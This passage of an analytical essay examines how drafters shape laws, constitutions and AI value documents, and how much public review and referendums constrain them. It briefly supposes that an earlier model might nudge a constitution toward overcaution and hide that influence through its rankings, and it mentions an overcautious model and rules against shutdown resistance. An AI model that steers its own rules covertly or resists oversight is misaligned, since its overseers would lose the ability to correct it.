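The reporters interviewed more than 50 sponsors of copied bills. Half knew they had sponsored a model bill, but 20 said they did not know where their bill came from or claimed to have written at least part of it. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania legislator, was stunned to learn that he had put his name to 72 copied bills, 13 of which became law. Pennsylvania legislators recruit co-sponsors with short memos that summarize a bill, and they do not have to disclose who wrote it. After learning more about two of the bills, Murt said he would reconsider his support.

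Professional drafting staff do not necessarily correct these drafts either. In Wisconsin, the Assembly speaker's office sent the legislature's nonpartisan lawyers a campus speech bill from the Goldwater Institute, a conservative think tank, and asked them to have it "drafted as stated". The director of Pennsylvania's drafting service said the service often copies from model bills itself and leaves the legislator to decide whether to use the result. These offices check whether a text works as law and leave legislators to judge whether it is a good idea.

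Legislators sometimes stopped a bill by asking the right questions. The Asbestos Transparency Act, an ALEC bill, required people with an asbestos-related cancer to seek money from a compensation trust before suing a company. In Colorado, its sponsor relied on expert witnesses to explain it. One was a lawyer who helped lead ALEC's civil justice task force and was a paid consultant to the US Chamber of Commerce's legal-reform arm. The sponsor later said he had not known about the Chamber connection. A Democratic member asked why the 26-page bill needed language that could confuse victims, and called it "a gift to defendants". Colorado rejected the bill in 2017 and 2018, but ALEC could still try the same text in other states. Legislators introduced it in at least 32 states, and it became law in 12.

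Defeat in the legislature isn't always the end, either. Wisconsin's campus-speech bill failed, but the state's university system put its ideas into new rules.

### A city law written by ChatGPT

In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councilor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, gave ChatGPT a 289-character instruction asking for a law to stop the water department from charging property owners to replace stolen meters. The chatbot produced eight articles and a justification. Rosário's office copied the text unchanged into the council's electronic system, according to an account on the Porto Alegre City Council website.

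ChatGPT ran out of space before finishing the bill. The council's drafting office noticed that the text was incomplete, and Rosário went back to the chatbot for the rest, according to Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024). The bill he filed, *Projeto de Lei Complementar* (Rosário, 2023), added a single new article to a 1987 law on water services. It then went to the council's legal office and its constitution and justice committee, according to the committee's report, the Porto Alegre City Council's *Parecer CCJ*. The council passed the bill unanimously, and it became law on November 23. Rosário did not reveal that ChatGPT had written it until after it became law.

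None of Rosário's 35 colleagues had known. He told the Associated Press, in a report carried by The Independent, that they would not even have voted on the bill if he had told them. The council's president called the law a dangerous precedent, though nothing in Brazilian law forbade it.

The council's staff caught a technical fault, and there is no sign that the law harmed anyone. The councilors might well have passed the same text if a lawyer had written it, so their unanimous vote does not show that they were careless. Rosário had also deliberately chosen a boring law that would pass easily, according to To Vima's *The City That's Trying to Replace Politicians With Computers*.

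ChatGPT suggested a provision that Rosário had not asked for, which excused owners from paying their water bill until the department replaced the meter. He liked the idea and kept it. A system that drafts for a busy legislator can therefore add policy as well as wording.

### Faster drafts and the people who check them

Members of Congress and their staff now use AI to draft amendments, prepare questions for hearings and sort letters from constituents, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). KMUW's *Some Kansas lawmakers use AI chatbots in the Statehouse* (2026) reports that Kansas has no restrictions on legislators' use of chatbots. Companies sell governments software that helps draft bills and forecasts whether they will pass, and according to Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*,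 no regulation requires a human to write legislative text.

Chatbots could weaken the advantage of writing the first draft. ALEC's bills appeal most to legislators with little time and few staff, and a chatbot can give those legislators a list of a bill's weak points and a draft amendment in minutes. In the earlier example, if the burden of amending a clause fell from 10 points to 2, captured drafters could get only 52 instead of 60. That assumes the chatbot detects the slant, which is less likely if the drafters used the same system.

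The same tools also let outside groups produce far more bills. In August 2026, The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* summarized reporting by Politico, which had spoken to eight current and former officials familiar with the House's drafting office. Congressional staff and outside groups were sending the office bills written with Claude and ChatGPT, and its lawyers were spending longer fixing them than they would have taken to write them from scratch.

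Suppose a drafting office used to write 100 bills at 10 hours each. If it now receives 200 AI-drafted bills that each take 12 hours to fix, its work rises from 1,000 hours to 2,400. Unless it hires more lawyers, it must delay bills or check them less thoroughly. Porto Alegre's drafting office caught the missing text in one short bill, but an office with twice as many bills as it can handle might miss a similar omission.

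### When legislators give up amendments on purpose

The US Congress has sometimes concluded that it would make better decisions if it could not amend the drafts before it. By the 1980s the country had more military bases than it needed, but each had a member of Congress who would fight to keep it open. After a 1977 law required notices and studies that made closures easy to obstruct, the Defense Department closed almost no major bases for a decade.

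An example shows why amendments were a problem. Suppose a country has 100 districts and 30 unneeded bases. Closing a base saves every district $1 million but costs the base's own district $40 million, so each closure is worth $60 million to the country. Keeping a base open costs each other district only $1 million, so the representative of the base's district can easily trade favors for votes to keep it. If all 30 representatives do this, no bases close and the country forgoes a gain of $1.8 billion.

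Congress can reject a list of military base closures only as a whole, under a procedure whose main form dates from 1990. The Defense Department proposes closures using published criteria. An independent commission holds public hearings and can change the list, and the president then accepts or returns it as a whole. The closures go ahead unless Congress passes a resolution rejecting the list, and the president can veto that resolution. Congress has never rejected a list. In 2005 the House voted 324 to 85 against blocking the latest one.

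The procedure gives drafters great power, since their text takes effect if legislators do nothing. It seems to have worked because the commission was a second set of drafters with reasons to disagree with the first. In 2005 it kept open the Portsmouth Naval Shipyard and the submarine base at New London, which the Pentagon had wanted to close. Towns responded to the procedure by hiring consultants and lobbyists to persuade the Pentagon and the commission, which now had the most influence over the outcome.

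A value document could face similar pressure if banks, retailers and insurers each asked legislators for a small exemption from the duty to put users first. A ban on amendments would stop legislators from adding these exemptions, but it would also stop them from removing any that four of the seven drafters had already written in.

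## What does the record of constitutional referendums show?

New constitutions are the clearest cases of a few people drafting a text for a whole electorate. In *The constitutional referendum in historical perspective*, Elkins and Hudson (2019) report that voters had ratified 69 of the 194 national constitutions in force in 2018. They also collected the results of 644 national votes on constitutional questions, from the French Revolution to 2016.

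| | Votes | Passed | Approval rate | Average yes vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New constitutions | 179 | 168 | 94% | 84% |
| Amendments | 451 | 277 | 61% | 73% |

Chile's voters have since rejected two drafts. According to a news report republished by Portside, 13 of 181 votes, or about 7 percent, ended in rejection. That total seems to add only Chile's two votes to the earlier 179, so it leaves out constitutions that voters approved after 2016, such as Cuba's in 2019.

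Elkins and Hudson don't report a separate approval rate for democracies, but they do estimate how democracy affects the result. A one-standard-deviation increase in democracy cut the probability of winning an amendment vote by 40 percent. In Switzerland, the median amendment in their data got only 48.8 percent of the vote. The estimate for new constitutions also pointed toward more rejections in democracies, but it was based on only 11 rejections and was not statistically significant. The 94 percent figure therefore probably overstates how likely a draft is to pass in a democracy, though the data don't show by how much.

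### What a 94 percent approval rate can mean

Voters may approve a constitution because they like it or because they fear what would happen if it were rejected, and in some countries they are not free to vote no. The approval rate would be high in all these cases.

Voters plausibly fear what would happen if they rejected a draft, because new constitutions almost always follow a crisis, such as a revolution, a lost war or the collapse of a regime (Elster 1995, *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*). France wrote its 1958 constitution soon after a military rebellion, and about four in five voters approved it. Charles de Gaulle had set out most of its principles in a speech twelve years earlier, and there is no sign that the coming referendum changed what he proposed.

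The average yes vote of 84 percent is far above the narrow wins that the agenda-setter model predicts. This may mean that most drafters stopped well short of what voters would have tolerated. But if the fallback is bad enough, captured drafters can write exactly what they want and still win by a landslide. Many of the most lopsided results also come from countries where the official count is suspect, and votes on new constitutions are more common in less democratic countries.

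Elkins and Hudson suggest another reason why voters approve whole constitutions more often than amendments. An amendment may be a paragraph long, while a constitution may run to 10,000 or 20,000 words on dozens of subjects. Voters who have no firm opinion of such a text may lean toward yes. They may also feel that the old order has failed and that a gamble is worth taking. Elkins and Hudson conclude that citizens who want to be able to stop a bad change should prefer votes on separate changes, held at long intervals.

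Drafters can also avoid a vote they expect to lose. Elkins and Hudson found 68 new constitutions that replaced ones requiring a referendum for amendments, and only 34 of the 68 went to the voters. Choosing the right subjects improves the chances of winning, too. *Getting to Yes* (Kildea 2025) reports that Australian states have won 75 percent of their constitutional referendums, compared with 18 percent for the federal government. The states have typically proposed uncontentious reforms that both main parties supported.

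This kind of selection doesn't explain every result. If it did, voters would reject drafts only when the government had to hold a referendum. That was the case in five of the 11 rejections, but in four others an ambitious president or an autocratic regime called an optional vote and misjudged how people would vote. Uruguay's military government, for example, lost in 1980 and put some of the rejected changes into effect anyway.

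The referendum result alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart. Surveys taken before drafting, with a separate question on each main issue, would show how closely the text matched what people wanted. If people voted yes because they feared what would follow rejection, support for the same draft should fall once rejection looks less dangerous. Researchers could test for a habit of saying yes by rewording the referendum question in a survey so that "no" approves the draft. To judge whether the vote was free, they would need to know whether opponents could campaign and whether independent observers could check the count.

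None of this would show directly whether the need for approval restrained the drafters. The best evidence of that would be drafts from before and after they learned there would be a vote, or records of what they said to each other about it.

### Elster's hourglass

Elster distinguishes two kinds of constraint on a constitutional assembly. Whoever sets up the assembly imposes upstream constraints, for example by choosing its members or telling it which subjects to leave alone. Ratification imposes downstream constraints. An assembly can often ignore upstream constraints once it has started. The delegates who met in Philadelphia in 1787 were told to revise the Articles of Confederation, the agreement that then joined the American states, but they wrote a new constitution instead. Downstream constraints are harder to ignore because the ratifiers have not yet acted.

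Elster (2008), in *The Optimal Design of a Constitution-making Process*, recommends a process shaped like an hourglass, which begins with wide public deliberation, narrows to an assembly that writes the text, and widens again to public deliberation and a referendum. He says the assembly should be large enough to prevent its members from bargaining over the text, but small enough for them to have a real exchange of views. The members should differ in what they want and what they know.

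An outside party would naturally target the drafting stage, the narrow middle of the hourglass. The hourglass design protects this stage partly by recording what the public wants before drafting starts, so that voters can later compare the draft with it. But voters still have to notice a skewed clause and be able to accept the consequences of rejecting the draft. Elster's advice on the assembly's membership may therefore matter as much as the referendum, since an outsider would find it harder to win over members who want different things.

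### Does opening the drafting matter more than the final vote?

In later work, Elster argued that ratification after a national debate matters more than citizens' direct input into the drafting. Eisenstadt, LeVan and Maboudi (2015), in *When Talk Trumps Text*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They studied 138 constitutions that 118 countries adopted between 1974 and 2011, and divided each process into drafting, debate and ratification. A stage scored 0 if leaders controlled it behind closed doors, 2 if the public had extensive and meaningful influence, and 1 for a mixture. For example, a free and fair referendum counted as full participation at the ratification stage.

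Eisenstadt and colleagues compared these scores with each country's level of democracy over the following decade, mainly using the Polity scale, which runs from −10 to +10. Countries that scored 0 at every stage averaged −3.2, and those that scored 2 at every stage averaged +5.3. When they considered the stages separately and controlled for factors such as income, population and foreign aid, only drafting had a statistically significant effect. Open drafting was associated with a Polity score about two to three points higher than closed drafting. They concluded that a referendum is unlikely to correct the "original sin" of shutting citizens out at the start.

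That result would be discouraging for anyone relying on a final vote to undo capture, but the evidence for it is limited. Only 17 constitutions had fully open drafting, compared with 50 that had fully open ratification. That is a small number, although tests for unusual cases did not change the result. In about ten of the 17, voters had elected a special body to write the text, so the finding may be as much about choosing the drafters as about consulting the public. The lack of a significant result for ratification also doesn't show that referendums have no effect.

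Whether democracy increased after most of the constitutions depends on the measure. On the Polity scale, it increased after 73 and fell or stayed the same after 45. On another index that Eisenstadt and colleagues used, it increased after 51 and decreased after 72.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate. A government that is already becoming more democratic may both invite citizens to help write a constitution and hold fairer elections afterwards. Eisenstadt and colleagues controlled for earlier levels of democracy and also used general strikes to try to isolate the effect of participation. Countries with more strikes in the three years before a new constitution tended to have a more participatory process. This method works only if strikes had no other effect on later democracy. That is a strong assumption, because unions that can organize a general strike can also press a government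 to respect an election result. The test also covered participation in the whole process, so it doesn't show which stage mattered most.

*Constitutional Change and Democratization* (2018) offers a competing explanation. It argues that the liberal side of democracy, such as limits on the executive and protection of civil liberties, is most likely to improve when several political forces cooperate on the text. Direct citizen involvement may be desirable for other reasons. Elkins and colleagues found some limited support for the hope that the final vote makes a constitution more legitimate and longer-lasting.

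All these studies measure what happened to a country afterwards, but none measures whether the referendum brought the text closer to what voters wanted, which is what matters most for capture.

### How much of the public's advice reaches the text?

In *The Veil of Participation*, Alexander Hudson (2021) tries to measure how much the public influenced the wording of constitutions in Brazil, South Africa and Iceland, which people often cite as models of public involvement. He concludes that participation has limited potential to change a constitution, and that its effect depends mainly on the strength of political parties. Strong parties are unlikely to take up the public's suggestions, while weaker ones are more responsive. In his view, participation is a veil that separates citizens from the elites who do the real drafting.

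In Iceland, almost 10 percent of the public's written proposals led to a change in the draft, particularly in the section on rights, according to an Oxford Internet Institute summary of an earlier article by Hudson. According to the summary, this share is remarkably high, probably because the drafters worked apart from parties and interest groups and so relied more on the public.

Three countries are too few to establish that party strength is the cause. Iceland also had only about 320,000 people, and its drafters published their work online as they went. As with public comments on agency rules, a count of changes doesn't show how much each one mattered.

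The drafters' distance from the parties became a problem once the draft was finished. Iceland's parliament can change the constitution only by passing the new text twice, with an election in between. In October 2012 about two-thirds of voters in an advisory referendum said that the draft should be the basis of a new constitution. On one of several other questions, 83 percent wanted natural resources that were not privately owned to become national property. Parliament did not hold a final vote on the draft before the election of April 2013. Parties skeptical of the draft then came to power, and the 1944 constitution stayed in force.

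Opponents could point out that only about half the electorate had voted, and some doubted the legal quality of the text. But the case shows how little an outside party may need to do. A fishing company that disliked the clause on natural resources would have needed only for legislators to do nothing, without having to win over the 25 drafters or the voters.

### Chile rejects a draft from the left and one from the right

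After mass protests in 2019, 78 percent of voters in a Chilean referendum chose to replace the constitution that dated from Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship. Voters then elected a convention in which the left held more than 70 percent of the seats. Clauses needed a two-thirds vote to pass, so the left could and mostly did ignore the right. The draft had 388 articles and would have abolished the Senate. In September 2022, voters rejected it by 61.9 to 38.1 percent, as reported in Reason's *Chile Rejects Constitution That Would Have Banned 'Job Insecurity'*.

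The following year Chileans elected a new council, and this time the right won about two-thirds of the seats. A clause needed three-fifths to pass, so the right could approve clauses without the left's votes. The Republican Party, a new right-wing organization, had enough seats to block any clause on its own, according to ConstitutionNet's *The Risks of Wholesale (and Ideologically Tilted) Constitutional Replacements*. In December 2023, 55.8 percent voted against the council's draft, with turnout at 85 percent, as Soto reports in *Two Drafts, Three Referendums, and Four Lessons for Constitution-making from Chile*.

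A scale from 0 on the left to 100 on the right shows how the same electorate could reject both drafts. If the median voter is at 50 and the existing constitution is at 75, she will accept any draft from 25 to 75, because it is at least as close to her position as the existing constitution. Drafts at 15 and 85 therefore both fail. The ratification requirement stopped two sets of drafters from imposing a text that most voters disliked, but it did not produce one that they liked, although polls during 2023 found that around 60 percent still wanted a new constitution.

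In the model, drafters who know the voters would not have gone so far. Chile's drafters had some reason to misjudge them, because voting was voluntary in the 2020 referendum and the convention election but compulsory in the referendum on the draft. In 2020, 78 percent of those who voted asked for a new constitution, but they were only about 40 percent of eligible voters. Convention members still spoke as though they represented the whole country. They were also working long days on hundreds of clauses, which left little time to find out what other people thought. The results of earlier constitutional referendums may have encouraged them too. Shortly before the 2022 vote, Hudson wrote in AGORA's *Chile's constitutional referendum* that rejections had been so rare that putting a constitution to voters could seem to have almost no downside for politicians. *Cases of Failed Amendments* also finds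 that those who proposed failed reforms in Chile and Italy had expected easy approval.

Evidence from Chile also helps separate the explanations for a yes or no vote. Carnegie Endowment (2022) notes that President Gabriel Boric signaled he would be open to an alternative if the draft failed, which encouraged people with doubts about it to vote no. A no vote no longer seemed to mean keeping Pinochet's constitution for good, so the fallback looked better. This probably helped the no campaign, but it can't be the main reason for the result, because polls had turned against the draft in April and Boric didn't make his offer until July.

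Chilean voters rejected both the first draft, which President Boric's side supported, and the second, which it opposed, so they weren't simply punishing an unpopular president. The first draft's length didn't lead voters to approve it by default, and the Carnegie Endowment thinks that its length and vagueness helped to defeat it.

The most useful comparison is between the two groups of drafters in the second process. Before the council met, Congress appointed 24 experts, half from the center-left and half from the right, to write a starting text. They reached broad agreement, and polls leaned in favor of the new constitution while they worked. Once the council took over, opinion moved steadily toward rejection. The Republican Party then submitted more than 400 amendments to the experts' text. The existing constitution, which would remain in force if voters rejected the draft, had not changed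 during those months, so it cannot explain the shift. But the shift began before the council had rewritten anything, which suggests that people were reacting to the new drafters as well as to the text. The public never voted on the experts' version, and it might have lost too.

The Republican Party had opposed replacing the constitution, so defeat hurt it less than it had hurt the left in 2022. There is no reason to think the party wanted to lose, since it campaigned for its own draft.

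A no vote worked better in France in 1946 than in Chile. In May, French voters rejected a constitution drafted by two left-wing parties that would have given almost all power to a single legislative chamber. They elected a new assembly in June, and in October they approved a revised text with a second chamber, a concession to the center and right parties that had opposed the first draft. In Chile, rejecting the left's draft gave the right a chance to write its own.

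### How American objections became the Bill of Rights

The conventions that considered the United States Constitution could debate every clause but had to accept or reject the text whole. Once nine of the thirteen states accepted it, it would take effect among those that had. Many critics wanted a second national convention to revise the text before ratification, but supporters refused, fearing that this would undo the agreement.

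In February 1788, the Massachusetts convention got around the problem by ratifying the Constitution without conditions while recommending amendments to be adopted afterwards. The vote was 187 to 168, so ten delegates could have reversed it by changing sides. Most of the states that voted later, including Virginia and New York, also recommended amendments. Doubtful delegates could now vote yes in return for a promise of amendments, though they could not enforce it.

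The consequence of rejecting the Constitution changed as the states voted. For the first states, rejection meant keeping the Articles of Confederation. After New Hampshire became the ninth state to ratify, in June 1788, it meant staying outside a union that would form regardless. New York ratified a month later by 30 votes to 27. Rhode Island held out until May 1790, after the Senate had passed a bill to cut off its trade. Some of these approvals are therefore weak evidence of how much delegates liked the Constitution.

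The promise led the first Congress to propose twelve amendments in 1789. By 1791 the states had ratified ten of them, now known as the Bill of Rights. North Carolina, which had refused to ratify the Constitution without such changes, joined the union soon after Congress proposed them. Daily Journal's *250 years later, the Constitution still knows how to facilitate change* treats the amendments as part of the original deal. One of the remaining two became the 27th Amendment in 1992, so this package accounts for 11 of the 27 amendments.

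Ratifiers with only a yes-or-no vote had changed the document, because the outcome was close and the drafters needed their votes. But the drafters kept much of the control over how it changed. James Madison, who had done much to shape the original text, chose which of the states' proposed amendments to put before Congress. He included many of the protections for individuals, such as freedom of speech and trial by jury, which did little to weaken the new government, and left out most of the proposals to reduce its powers. Several states had asked for limits on Congress's power to levy direct taxes, but when a member of the House tried to add one, the House rejected it by a wide margin.

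## What approval do documents that set AI values face today?

Nobody outside an AI company can reject its value document, although governments can regulate the models it covers. By contrast, the state conventions of 1788 could at least reject the American constitution. AI companies ask for comments, run surveys or invite reviewers, and then decide for themselves what to change. The nearest precedent for a binding vote is Facebook, which let its users vote on its rules between 2009 and 2012.

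| Process | Drafters | The public's part | Who had the last word | What stood if people objected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's rules, 2009–2012 | Facebook | Comment, then vote | Facebook, unless 30 percent of users voted | Facebook's choice |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Researchers, using public statements | Propose statements and vote on them | Researchers | Anthropic's own constitution |
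| EU code of practice, 2024–2025 | Experts the Commission appointed | Comments and meetings | Commission and member states, then each company | Legal duties under the AI Act |
| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | OpenAI | Rank sample answers | OpenAI | The existing Model Spec |
| Anthropic's constitution, 2026 | Anthropic staff, with input from Claude models | Feedback after publication | Anthropic | The published text |
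| Microsoft's draft code, 2026 | Microsoft | Comment for six weeks | Microsoft | Microsoft's choice |

In all six cases, the organizers or their appointed drafters also framed the questions and wrote the starting text, or at least the first examples.

### Anthropic's constitution and the models that commented on it

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published on January 21, 2026, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave and states that it is the final authority on that vision. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, says the drafters asked outside experts for feedback during drafting. Anthropic did not describe a public comment period or a vote.

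Anthropic had trained Claude on a version of its constitution before most people could read it. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) reports that Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a version of the document in late 2025, and that Amanda Askell, one of its two lead authors, confirmed that Anthropic had used it in training. Readers could still criticize the constitution when Anthropic published it in January 2026, and the company expects to revise it, but the text stays the same if the company doesn't act on a criticism. Anthropic also gave up its copyright, so anyone may publish a rival version, but that version affects no model until a developer trains on it.

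Anthropic invited the outside reviewers. Willison noticed that two of the fifteen people listed were Catholic clergy, one of them a bishop with a background in moral theology. An invitation to review a draft is not a sign of capture, but Anthropic did choose whose objections it would hear before publication.

The list of authors also includes "several Claude models", so earlier models could comment on the text before the public could. Askell and colleagues say they want Claude to understand the document's values and ideally agree with them, because they think merely imposed values are brittle. They ask current models for feedback and hope to develop more formal ways of doing so, but a model's disagreement doesn't block anything.

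Anthropic then uses Claude models to write training conversations based on the constitution and to rank possible responses, and it can train later models on the results. So the same family of models may advise the drafters and interpret what they wrote. If an earlier model were slightly too cautious, it might favor cautious wording when the drafters asked for its opinion, and later rank the more cautious of two answers higher. That ranking would hide the model's influence on the wording.

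That failure is possible, but nothing Anthropic has published shows that it happened. Naming models as contributors doesn't show which passages they influenced. Anthropic could make this easier to check by publishing the models' suggestions next to the drafters' decisions. It could also ask models from other developers to review the same draft, since they would be less likely to share any slant Claude has.

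### OpenAI asks a thousand people to rank answers

OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec in 2024. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can comment or propose a change, dozens have written parts of the text, and a group drawn from many departments approves the final version. An outside party would need to persuade more people than if the document had two lead authors, unless it could focus on the approving group.

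People outside OpenAI can send feedback on its Model Spec but have no vote. OpenAI reports that public feedback has led to many changes, and *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) credits outside comments for part of the February 2025 update. The public rarely has much time to comment before a rule matters, because the Spec usually describes behavior no more than three months ahead of what OpenAI's models already do.

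OpenAI's most ambitious attempt to consult the public was a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, described in *Collective alignment* (2025). Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of five to 20 prompts on subjects where people might disagree and explained their choices, but didn't read the Spec.

OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with this model about 80 percent of the time. The researchers looked for patterns in the disagreements and used them to propose changes to the Spec, sometimes by having a model suggest new wording and sometimes by reading the responses themselves. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest.

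The 80 percent figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that this model had previously been trained on human preferences. If that training pushed its reading toward answers people like, the figure would overstate how well the Spec itself matches public opinion. If the figure counts pairs of answers, random guessing would score 50 percent.

OpenAI also chose the prompts and produced the four answers that participants ranked for each one. Participants could also write their own criteria for a good answer, which gave them some way to point out a missing option. But if all four answers to a question about mattresses recommended the business's own brand, the rankings alone could show only which recommendation people disliked least, not that most of them wanted an independent comparison.

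The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. A public decision would matter most on these subjects, but the company kept the final decision. OpenAI had a serious reason for caution, because someone who sees one request for a political message aimed at a particular kind of voter may find it harmless, and the survey did not prompt participants to consider what would happen if a campaign made a million such requests. However, OpenAI did not ask the participants afterward whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

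### Microsoft publishes a draft first

Microsoft asked the public to comment on its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct before using it in training. It published the draft, which covers the models it builds in-house, and the call for comments on September 14, 2026 (Microsoft AI, *Humanist AI in practice*, 2026). Gibson's *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (2026) reported that the consultation would last six weeks, so it should have closed in late October. The company planned to publish a revised version toward the end of the year and use it for models from 2027, according to Woollacott's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (2026). No revision appears to have come out by early December.

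The draft contains red lines that neither users nor the businesses deploying a model can override. They rule out help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, deception that evades human oversight, and resistance to shutdown by authorized people. Few commenters are likely to object to these, but the less prominent rules are more open to dispute. Gibson reports, for example, that models must stay strictly within the bounds that operators set. A commenter might ask what a model should do when those bounds work against the user, and this is the dispute that the companies in the panel of seven would want to win.

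Microsoft's timetable gives comments a better chance of affecting the models than they would have after training. But Microsoft, unlike an American agency, has no legal duty to answer serious objections. It could help outsiders judge the consultation by publishing the comments and its reasons for accepting or rejecting them.

### How 1,127 statements became 75 principles

The public came closest to writing an AI constitution in 2023, when Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans to help pick rules for a chatbot. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes through Polis, an online platform where people vote on each other's statements. The researchers trained a small model on the resulting constitution of 75 principles and compared that model with one trained on Anthropic's own constitution.

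*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) and Anthropic's earlier announcement of the same name give an unusually frank account of the decisions the researchers made.

They first chose a sample of participants that matched American adults in age, gender, income and region. They admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. In pilot tests without this filter, many people were confused.

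The researchers then wrote 21 seed statements to give the first participants something to vote on. Seven came directly from Anthropic's constitution. Huang and colleagues think the seeds made little difference, since 275 statements remained after moderation and only the earliest voters were especially likely to see the seeds. That seems plausible for the votes, but the seeds may also have suggested to people what kind of rule to write. A second sample with different seeds would have tested this.

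The Collective Intelligence Project alone moderated the statements, using criteria it and Anthropic had set in advance, and removed about three-quarters of them. Many of the rejected statements were duplicates or nonsense, but others were substantive. One proposed that the AI system should report illegal activity, and the moderators rejected it because a constitution could not give the model a means of reporting anything. A participant might reply that the public was entitled to ask for a change in the product.

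The researchers selected among the remaining 275 statements using a formula that protects minorities. Polis had sorted participants into two groups with different patterns of opinion. For each statement, the researchers estimated the share of each group that would agree and multiplied the two shares. A statement with 80 percent support in both groups scored 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement with equal support in the two groups needed about 85 percent in each. If 95 percent of one group agreed, it still needed 76 percent of the other. The researchers set the cut-off by accepting the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number they had counted in Anthropic's constitution, rather than by choosing a fair standard of agreement. They wanted documents of similar length because they knew their training method worked on Anthropic's. The length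 of the company's text therefore determined how popular a public idea had to be.

The formula also excluded statements on which the groups disagreed, including one that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. A model trained on the public constitution will still get questions that involve this conflict, and where the document gives no guidance, its answers depend on the developer's other training.

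Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions that began "Choose the response that". Merging three statements against racism and sexism into one kept the document short, but it also removed evidence that several people had raised the issue independently. Anthropic's own constitution was repetitive, using the word "harmless" six times. Anthropic acknowledged that keeping the duplicates might have represented majority opinion better, and was unsure whether merging them was right.

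### What the public's model did differently

About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described good behavior than bad behavior to avoid.

The two models did about equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the difference was especially large for disability. It also answered some questions that the other model avoided. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why the evidence shows the landing was real, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution refused to answer.

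The safety comparison is less clear. The 2023 announcement reported no significant differences in how helpful or harmless people found the models. Huang and colleagues later reported a barely statistically significant gap of 22 points on the harmlessness scale in favor of Anthropic's constitution. But they label the same scores "harmfulness" in their table, so the direction of the gap is uncertain.

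Some decisions made during training may have mattered as much as the public's votes. The first models were so cautious about harm that one answered "hey" with an apology for its previous responses. The team fixed this by giving less weight to the training data on harmlessness, which changed the model's behavior without changing the constitution. The team also trained both models on the same prompts, which Anthropic called a likely mistake. If none of those prompts raised the subject of a principle, it would have had little chance to affect the model, however many people had voted for it.

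The exercise did not bind Anthropic, which kept its own constitution for its products. But in 2024 Anthropic added a principle on respect for disability rights to Claude 3's constitution, and it credited the exercise for the idea.

Later researchers have tried to reduce hand editing. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) presents a method that builds a constitution from people's general statements about AI and their reasons for preferring one answer to another. People preferred the result to a constitution from an earlier automated method. Researchers designed the algorithms that produced both constitutions, so this preference doesn't show that people would choose the newer one over one they wrote themselves.

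### The European code and its thousand participants

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the largest recent case of a small group drafting AI rules in consultation with a large one, though it covers companies' duties on transparency, copyright and safety rather than a model's values. The European Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the first meeting in September 2024. The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, took comments on each, and published the final code on July 10, 2025, more than two months late.

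Participants could comment on the drafts but not vote on them. The Commission and a board representing the member states approved the code on August 1. Each AI company then chose whether to sign. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the law, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Two things limited what companies could gain by refusing to sign the code. The AI Act, the law behind the code, applied to them whether they signed or not, so a company that refused would have to show compliance another way. And if the drafters had failed to produce an adequate code, the Commission could have written common rules itself. But a code that no major company signed would have embarrassed the Commission, which gave the companies some leverage. The drafters therefore had to consider the wishes of the firms they were writing rules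 for, even if those firms had not captured them.

In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, reported that the organizers had invited model providers to separate workshops with the chairs. Most other participants had to rely on written comments and large online meetings, where they could vote for the questions they wanted answered. The two groups argued that this gave the industry a structural advantage.

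The AI Act lets the AI Office invite providers to participate in drawing up a code, while civil society groups, academics and others may "support the process". The distinction has a practical basis, since providers know whether a proposed test is feasible. But a meeting with only providers also lets them argue that a feasible test is too expensive, with nobody from the other groups present.

Critics also pointed to changes in the text. The third draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of risks that companies must assess to a list of further risks they might consider, and several members of the European Parliament protested. The timing fits the critics' account but doesn't prove that the workshops caused the change. The chairs may instead have concluded that the law did not support the stricter version.

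### Facebook lets its users vote

Facebook began holding votes after users protested in February 2009 against new terms that seemed to give the company permanent rights over what they posted. Mark Zuckerberg withdrew the terms and promised users a say. Under the new system, a proposed change that drew more than 7,000 comments would go to a vote. The result would bind the company if more than 30 percent of active users took part, and would otherwise be advisory.

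| Vote | Ballots cast | Result | Votes needed to bind Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | about 666,000 | 74 percent for the new terms | about 60 million |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | 87 percent against the changes | about 270 million |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | 88 percent against the changes | about 300 million |

Turnout in Facebook's user votes never reached half of 1 percent. In 2009 voters backed the new terms that Facebook wanted, and Facebook adopted them. In June 2012 it went ahead with changes to its data policy that most voters had rejected. The last vote was on a package that included abolishing the voting system and letting Facebook share data with services it owned, such as Instagram. Users voted against it by 589,141 to 79,731, but Facebook put it into effect.

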